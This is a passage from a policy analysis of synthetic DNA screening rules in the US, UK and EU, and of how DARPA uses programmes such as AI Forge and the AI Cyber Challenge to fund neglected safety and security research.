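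Congress could set binding rules for suppliers. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, under which the commerce secretary would write the rules. Suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers and undergo audits, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill (2026). Representatives August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, have a narrower bill in the House, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

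Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and pass one bill early in the next Congress. A law would last longer than NSTM-6, which any later president could withdraw, as Trump did with the AI order that led to the 2024 framework.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would require suppliers to check that customers were legitimate and to report worrying orders to the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

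| Rules | Who must screen | Enforcement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, NSTM-6 | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded laboratories | NIST tests suppliers, and buyers can lose funding | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 |
| US Senate bill | Suppliers, including those with only private customers | Audits and civil penalties | In committee |
| UK guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None | Published, with a law under consideration |
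| EU Biotech Act | Any business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | National audits, and fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the European proposal, which would cover private research, unlike current US policy. But member states would enforce it, so a supplier might face stricter audits in one country than in another.

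### How much of the market screening covers

The size of the synthetic DNA market is better documented than the share of it that suppliers screen. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. China has about 34 per cent of the suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, but no national screening guidance. Some of its largest suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and say they follow its screening rules.

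Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) presents these as targets, so the industry has presumably not reached them yet. Even if 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those recognised a dangerous order, 28 per cent of all companies would still miss it. The share of dangerous orders missed could be higher or lower, because the companies vary greatly in size.

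Benchtop synthesisers are harder to cover. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that some of those the health department consulted before revising its guidance in 2023 said the machines posed at least as much risk as DNA from a supplier. The 2024 framework covered their sale, and manufacturers were to build in screening. NSTM-6 goes further by requiring any machine bought under it to refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised. The machine can work offline only under conditions that NIST has checked. If this works, someone outside the laboratory will again see what the laboratory is making.

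But the rule applies only to new machines for federally funded laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns in Wang Fang's article that many machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to. Old machines will eventually wear out, so the gap should shrink among federally funded users, but it will remain among private users unless Congress acts.

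### Channels beyond DNA suppliers

A DNA order can reveal an attempt to obtain dangerous material, but agencies need other sources to learn what new techniques make possible and whether an outbreak has begun.

| Channel | What it can warn of | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | An attempt | The DNA supplier or its screener |
| Notices to product regulators | A capability | The company developing the product |
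| FBI contacts with laboratories | Mainly an attempt | Scientists and laboratory staff |
| Disclosure of weaknesses | A capability | The researchers and companies that find them |
| Biological tests of AI models | A capability | Usually the AI developer |
| Disease surveillance | An outbreak | Clinics, laboratories and public health agencies |

A company that wants to sell an engineered product generally has to tell a regulator first, whoever funded the research. Before testing a new drug in people, for example, the company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) details of how it makes the drug and what happened in earlier tests. The FDA then has 30 days to stop the trial from starting.

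The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires 90 days' notice before a company begins commercial production of certain new microbes that combine genetic material from different genera, and 60 days' notice before many field tests of them. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) controls the import, interstate movement and outdoor release of engineered organisms that might harm plants. All three systems have exemptions.

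These notices give officials far more technical detail than a DNA order, but they arrive late. DARPA was paying Moderna to develop mRNA antibodies in 2013, but the company would not have had to tell the FDA about the chikungunya antibody until it was ready to test it in people, about five years later. Regulators also look for particular harms, such as side effects in patients or damage to crops, and may have no reason to ask whether someone could misuse the underlying method. A company that makes an alarming discovery and drops the project may never have to notify them.

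The FBI relies on personal contacts to hear about dangerous biotechnology. For years it has assigned a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction to each field office. These agents get to know people at universities, companies and the community laboratories where amateurs share equipment, so that those people know whom to call with a concern. A colleague may notice that someone is lying about an experiment or asking for unusual access, which checking a DNA sequence would not reveal. But scientists may hesitate to report a colleague on a vague suspicion, and amateurs may be wary of an agency that can also arrest them.

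Personal contacts are little help if the FBI does not know that a laboratory exists. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that other unlicensed laboratories operated until someone found them by accident. It adds that border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

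Researchers can also warn companies and governments about weaknesses in their safeguards. In October 2025, a study in *Science* described a flaw in software that DNA suppliers use for screening. Screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers and companies had good reason to cooperate, as did OpenAI and Anthropic when they told the government about weaknesses in cryptography. Suppliers may be less willing to share information about suspicious customers, because doing so could breach confidentiality or lead to lawsuits. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* therefore argues for a "safe harbor" that would legally protect companies that share such information.

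AI developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and CAISI can run its own tests under its voluntary agreements. The results can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone tries to use it. However, the Belfer Center describes the companies' safety frameworks as unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. Testing what a model can explain also does not show whether an untrained person could carry out the laboratory work.

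General AI models are only part of the problem. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments. The Hindustan Times article cites the study as evidence that AI can now help design a complete virus.

### Disease surveillance

A government can learn of an outbreak even if the laboratory that caused it reports nothing. Doctors send samples from sick patients for testing, and public health agencies look for unusual clusters of illness. Some American emergency departments send anonymised patient data to a national system that monitors for sudden rises in symptoms. Wastewater testing can show that an infection is spreading before many people have seen a doctor.

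Most medical tests detect only particular germs, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can detect an organism nobody thought to look for. The Belfer Center recommends this sequencing and better monitoring of wastewater and air, because public health agencies often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

If infections double every three and a half days, an outbreak grows sixteenfold in two weeks. An agency that detects it two weeks sooner would have 100 cases to trace instead of 1,600. But the first patients are already ill by then, and surveillance gives no warning of a dangerous experiment if the pathogen never escapes.

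Finding the source of an outbreak may also take years. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations lay along a line downwind of a military plant. Disease surveillance can show a government that it needs to act, but it may not reveal who was responsible or whether the same laboratory is about to make another mistake.

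### The case for and against mandatory screening

Supporters of mandatory screening argue that because suppliers compete on price, the cost of screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. The Institute for Progress described this as a market failure in 2023, noting that the expense of checking orders and customers had made screening inconsistent. A law covering all suppliers would remove the disadvantage. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for such a law, together with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

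The manufacturers' support is evidence that they can tolerate the rules, though they also stand to gain from them. A large supplier already has screening staff and can spread the cost over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench such companies and disadvantage smaller rivals. They suggest expanding the market for independent screening services, so that a small supplier could hire one instead of building its own system.

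The cost of screening orders has long troubled the DNA synthesis industry. Synthetic DNA cost more than $10 per nucleotide in 2002 and has since become over a thousand times cheaper, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. At those prices, a gene of 1,000 nucleotides would have fallen from about $10,000 to about $10, less than a specialist might charge for half an hour's review. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed to save money by replacing human review with an automatic check against a list. They dropped the idea within months, after critics objected that it would be less effective than what many companies already did. But few orders need a specialist, so a supplier can spread the cost of review over all the others.

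Privacy is a more serious problem for companies that keep their research secret. A DNA order can reveal which drug a company is developing, and hackers could steal a record that is kept for eight years. Early screening software ran on the supplier's own computers for this reason. Newer systems can use cryptography to check a sequence without showing it to the company that runs the check. The customer's identity is harder to protect because the supplier has to know it, and the FBI needs it to investigate.

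Some opponents fear that strict rules would send business abroad. ChinaTalk accepts that customers could turn to suppliers in more permissive countries and wants screening on the agenda of the US-China talks. A British law would have this problem too, because Britain is a much smaller market. But the American rules could apply to any supplier that sells to American customers, wherever it is based. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that suppliers that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. Mehta and Hopkins think that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The rules would have little effect on foreign suppliers with no American customers.

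In Wang Fang's article, Gronvall objects that ordering DNA is only one way to obtain a dangerous organism. She therefore wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other preparations that would help against any pandemic. Her objection is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, but a weak reason to exempt private customers, who order the same material from the same suppliers. Some of those suppliers already screen them.

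The case for a universal duty is therefore strong, provided that small suppliers can buy screening as a service and that the law protects customers' designs. The duty would also need to cover reporting, because if Congress required suppliers only to screen and refuse dangerous orders, the FBI might still not learn of an attempt by someone at a privately funded laboratory. Congress could build on the direct reports that screeners make under NSTM-6 by extending them to every order that a verified screener flags.

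## What DARPA can still do with small sums

A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders can work only if someone has developed software that recognises dangerous sequences. Suppliers have little reason to pay for that research, but an agency with a modest budget can fund it. The Institute for Progress focused its 2023 advice to DARPA on opportunities of this kind, recommending that the agency fund work that competing firms neglect, revive prizes and similar rewards, help companies adopt existing safeguards, and bring companies together to share what they know about threats.

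### Work that competing companies neglect

A free security tool helps even the companies that did not pay for it, so each company has a reason to let another pay. The Institute feared that closely competing AI developers would spend too little on protecting their models from cyberattack and espionage, and would not share what they learned with rivals. It wanted DARPA to fund early research through to a public, working demonstration, and to draw more researchers into the subject.

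Some parts of biotechnology also get little private money. Investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into the industry, according to Breaking Defense's *Promising biotech startups ‘dying on the vine’*, but most of it goes to medicines and other products with an obvious market. Much less goes to lighter body armour and anti-corrosion coatings made with engineered organisms. The Pentagon put $87 million over seven years into BioMADE, a partnership that develops biological manufacturing, and companies and universities added $187 million. Some of these partners might have spent the money anyway, but the Pentagon supplied nearly a third of the total, far above its share of biotechnology funding as a whole.

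Research on safeguards has had mixed results. In 2017 DARPA committed $65 million to seven teams in its Safe Genes programme, which sought ways to limit or reverse gene editing. One worry was the gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because nearly all offspring inherit it. In 2019 a team led by the Broad Institute in Massachusetts reported small molecules that block Cas9, the enzyme that cuts DNA in the most common form of gene editing. This was a scientific advance, but the molecules appear to have remained mainly research tools. Gene drives are still largely experimental, so few developers need a way to stop one.

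The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, had more success in getting a safeguard into use. Its Fun GCAT programme, also begun in 2017, paid for software to judge what a DNA sequence does as well as which organism it resembles. Under the programme, Raytheon BBN developed a screening tool called FAST-NA, which it now sells. DNA suppliers were already screening orders, so demand for the tool already existed. FAST-NA was also one of the tools in the October 2025 study that exposed a flaw in screening software, which shows that a safeguard needs money for upkeep after the research programme ends.

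### AI Forge

The White House called for a DARPA programme on neglected AI research in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced the programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, with CAISI as a close collaborator. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) gives much the same reason for the programme as the Institute had, that many AI problems important to national security lack immediate commercial applications.

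AI Forge covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* defines interpretability as making a system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people, and control as finding strong, verifiable evidence that a model stays within set limits. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. In its accompanying report, DARPA (2026) says it wants to reduce the risk of this research enough for frontier AI companies to invest in it.

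*DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a blog about research grants, lists 15 research challenges and puts each project at $750,000 to $3 million. Funding one project per challenge at the highest price would cost $45 million, about 0.006 per cent of the four largest technology companies' planned capital spending in 2026. AI companies' spending on these three subjects would be a better comparison, but they do not publish that figure. Several have their own interpretability teams, so DARPA may find interpretability less neglected than DNA screening was.

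In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. This is not surprising, because the programme had launched less than three months earlier and universities had until 22 June to describe their expertise. But AI developers can release several models in the time it takes to start a university project, so the researchers may end up studying a design that the companies have already replaced.

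DARPA is also trying an approach that depends less on the companies. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that engineers can check a system's conclusions by logical proof. DARPA considers the usual industry method, attaching reasoning tools to a large language model, too weak to guarantee safe behaviour. If CLARA works, the armed forces could use the result in their own systems whether or not commercial developers adopt it.

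### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's largest recent prize competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research. Teams had to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Hospitals, utilities and most large companies depend on such software, but volunteers often maintain it.

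Forty-two teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and DARPA (2024) gave each of the seven finalists $2 million after the semifinal. In the final, in the summer of 2025, their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software. In *SoK*, a study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report that a repair could earn up to six points and proof that a flaw existed up to two. Later submissions earned fewer points, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score. DARPA could therefore steer the work through the scoring rules, much as it does through milestones in a contract. The finalists also had to publish their systems as open-source software, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

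The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts the contest's total prize money at $30.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for their models, or $1.05 million in all, and Microsoft provided cloud credits and advice.

| Result of the final | Figure |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws that at least one team found | 54 (86%) |
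| Planted flaws that at least one team repaired | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to submit a repair | 45 minutes |
| Average cost of a successful task | About $152 |
| Real flaws, in DARPA's first count | 18 |

The figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The agency first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent. Some of the improvement came from changes to the rules, because the semifinal had run the systems in a more restrictive environment and accepted a repair only from a team that had found the flaw itself.

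The $152 figure is the cost per successful task, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scoring contribution as a successful task, including a correct judgement on somebody else's report. It is therefore not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or roughly $6,600 for each planted flaw they found together. Running one system would cost less than running all seven on the same code, but it would find fewer flaws.

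Later counts of the real flaws are higher than DARPA's. Zhang and colleagues report 25 in ten projects and repairs for 12 of them. Woeste reports that engineers reproduced 27 problems, though an existing testing service had already found one of them, and the maintainers of some projects would not regard all of them as security flaws.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the contest was easier than the headline results suggest. Fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws on its own. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin largely because its system kept running while others broke down. Even the two top-ranked systems got between 16 and 21 per cent of their repairs wrong. Members of the winning team and staff of the company that organised the contest helped write the study, and they had no obvious reason to play down the contest's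 achievements.

### When a prize can change a company's plans

The Institute for Progress accepted that DARPA's prizes had lost some of their appeal, because private investment had grown and government money comes with burdensome conditions. How much this matters depends on what a company can expect to gain by entering a contest. That gain is p(M + V) − C, where p is the company's chance of success, M is what success would be worth in the market, V is the prize and C is the cost, including the profit its staff would have earned on other work.

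All the figures in the table are invented, including the $20 million prize and each entrant's 25 per cent chance of winning it.

| Project | Market value | Cost | Expected gain without prize | Expected gain with prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular AI product at a large company | $1 billion | $100 million | $150 million | $155 million |
| A security tool at the same company | $12 million | $100 million | −$97 million | −$92 million |
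| The same security tool at a small firm | $12 million | $5 million | −$2 million | $3 million |

The prize changes only the small firm's decision. The large company would make the popular product anyway and lose money by moving its best engineers to the security tool. DARPA would have to offer it almost $400 million, about a tenth of the agency's annual budget, to make the switch worthwhile.

The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge were mostly university groups and specialist security firms, for whom $4 million was a lot of money. The same amount is about 0.005 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its November 2026 share sale. The leading AI companies lent their models to the contest but did not compete.

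Prize entrants also have to pay for their own work until they win. DARPA reduced this problem by paying every finalist a year before the competition ended. It could instead pay at agreed milestones or guarantee a loan, two alternatives the Institute suggests. An advance market commitment, a promise to buy a set quantity of a product that does not exist yet, would suit a product with few private buyers, such as a vaccine for a rare infection. It would do little for a coding assistant that millions of people already want to buy.

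The Institute also suggested making prizes larger by pooling money with other agencies or companies, and named a $1 million OpenAI grant programme for defensive cyber research as a possible partner. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took a similar approach, with ARPA-H as a partner and help from four AI companies. However, DARPA had probably settled much of the plan before the Institute submitted its comment, because it announced the contest only two months later, in August 2023.

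The companies' credits added only about 3 per cent to the prize pot. Access to their models mattered more, because it let small teams build on technology they could not have afforded to develop. According to Zhang and colleagues, about 94 per cent of the teams' spending on language models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. DARPA thus changed what outsiders built with the leading models, but not how the companies trained them. Its rules also gave the teams little incentive to develop open-weight models, and only one team used an open-weight model it had adapted itself. A separate prize for systems that run on such models could have made the winners less dependent on the companies.

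### Getting safeguards into use

In *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), former DARPA programme managers John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt doubt that the United States needs more research of this kind. They argue that the country's real advantage has been its "diffusion capacity", the ability to adopt inventions and spread them through the economy. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's research on the late nineteenth century, when the United States invented less than the European powers but grew quickly by putting inventions to use. In their view, copying DARPA in every field would not solve the problem of diffusion.

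Paschkewitz and Patt blame the gaps between the people who would have to cooperate. Academics earn promotion by publishing, venture capitalists usually want their money back within ten years, and companies have closed most of the corporate laboratories that once connected research with products. Public money goes mainly to the early stages. They want more of it to help new technologies grow, through purchase commitments and loans that share the risk with private investors.

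One model for DARPA is the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor. In the 1920s and 1930s it tested wing shapes in its own wind tunnels and published the results as tables and drawings that aircraft engineers could use directly. It influenced an industry without financing the manufacturers. Another model is SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers formed in the late 1980s. The companies and the Pentagon paid for research on shared manufacturing problems. The government contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA, so this was a much more expensive way to spread knowledge than publishing tables.

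The aftermath of the AI Cyber Challenge supports their emphasis on adoption. In March 2026, seven months after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described all seven published systems as largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Many depended on computing infrastructure that existed only for the contest. Publishing the code had satisfied DARPA's condition, but a volunteer with one computer could not do much with it. Chin and colleagues wrote software to run the systems elsewhere, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, adopted it in April.

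DARPA set aside $1.4 million to reward finalists for finding and fixing real flaws after the contest. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agency paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 a flaw. This looks like very good value compared with the $30.5 million prize pot, although that larger sum had paid for the systems that made the later work possible.

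The teams have kept finding flaws. Woeste reports that one team, FuzzingBrain, found 62 in 26 open-source projects, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 of these flaws and repaired 36. But wrong repairs are still a problem. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) cites a manual review of 630 AI-generated repairs in which 20 to 40 per cent were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Experts therefore still have to review the repairs, and open-source projects lack expert time.

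Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, the third-place team, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some operators did not see how the systems would work with their equipment, and others wanted to use them but could not get permission. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, has done better working with the health department to look for flaws in medical devices. The department already dealt with the manufacturers, so it could make introductions that DARPA could not.

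Defence biotechnology has a similar problem. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) found that many inventions lack a "transition partner", an organisation with the interest and money to develop them further and put them to use. The report recommends test sites where military users could compare a biological material with the one they already have. Even test sites might not have been enough for Safe Genes, because hardly anyone is selling the products that the programme's tools protect against.

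Paschkewitz and Patt write mainly about economic growth and competition with China, so their argument needs care when applied to dangerous technology. The Institute for Progress was worried that AI models and DNA synthesisers already spread too easily. A tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, which Zhang and colleagues list among the risks of publishing the contest's systems. An agency concerned with safety therefore has to favour tools that help defenders more than attackers. Automatic repair is a reasonable choice, because attackers have little use for it.

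Their case against founding more agencies is also compatible with the Institute's advice that DARPA treat adoption as a separate area of investment. For example, DARPA could turn early methods for test attacks on DNA synthesisers into free software and data sets that any manufacturer could use. Research and adoption compete for the same budget, but the Cyber Challenge needed both. The contest produced the systems, which might have gone unused without the later prizes and repair work.

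### What DARPA can learn by bringing companies together

The Institute expected a further benefit if DARPA became a trusted go-between for companies and universities. The agency would help them share warnings about threats and would see more of the latest work. It could then recover a little of the early knowledge it once gained by funding research.

The Cyber Challenge gave a kind of early warning. In August 2025, it showed publicly that AI systems could find and repair flaws in large programs without help. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview eight months later alarmed much of the business world, but the former contestants were largely unsurprised. A researcher at Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that they had been living in that world "for a while". The contest results gave officials who had followed them reason to expect a model like Mythos, but not enough information to predict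 its abilities or release date.

The contest showed DARPA what clever outsiders could do with released models, but gave it no right to see what the developers were training next. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Theori relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which any customer could buy. DARPA also learned less than it might have about why systems failed. Zhang and colleagues complain that the organisers collected data for scoring and live monitoring, which made failures hard to explain afterwards.

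AI Forge may not bring DARPA much closer to unreleased models. It asked universities, not companies, to describe what they could contribute. According to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, members are to share the results, preferably as open-source software. That makes sense for a public good, but a frontier developer might hesitate to contribute its most valuable methods. Companies have less to lose by sharing information about a common threat, such as a criminal group trying to steal model weights.

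### Whether NASA's partnership with SpaceX is a model

The Institute for Progress cited NASA as evidence that an agency can accept a smaller role and remain influential. NASA used to manage its space missions from beginning to end. It then partnered with private companies such as SpaceX and, in the Institute's view, kept a major role in shaping the future of space exploration.

NASA's contribution was substantial, however. In 2006 it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million, as the company met agreed milestones, to develop a rocket and a capsule that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA later raised the total to $396 million. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of money, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion. SpaceX designed and owned the vehicles and could sell launches to others, but NASA decided what the vehicles had to do at the space station.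 SpaceX later had to meet NASA's safety requirements before it could carry astronauts.

This was a looser version of the arrangement under which the Air Force and NASA had bought integrated circuits. The government gave up control of the design but remained the customer the company most needed. Frontier AI developers do not need DARPA in the same way, and DARPA does not buy finished products. Even a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop its two restrictions on Claude.

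SpaceX now has millions of private customers through Starlink, its satellite internet service. NASA still buys launches from SpaceX and sets the terms for its own astronauts, but the company could now survive losing a NASA contract much more easily than in 2008.

The NASA model fits areas where a government agency can still be the first large customer. Sensors that detect engineered microbes are one example, since their main buyers would be armed forces and public health agencies. DARPA could pay a company as it reached development milestones and leave it free to sell the sensor to other customers, provided another agency had agreed in advance to buy it.
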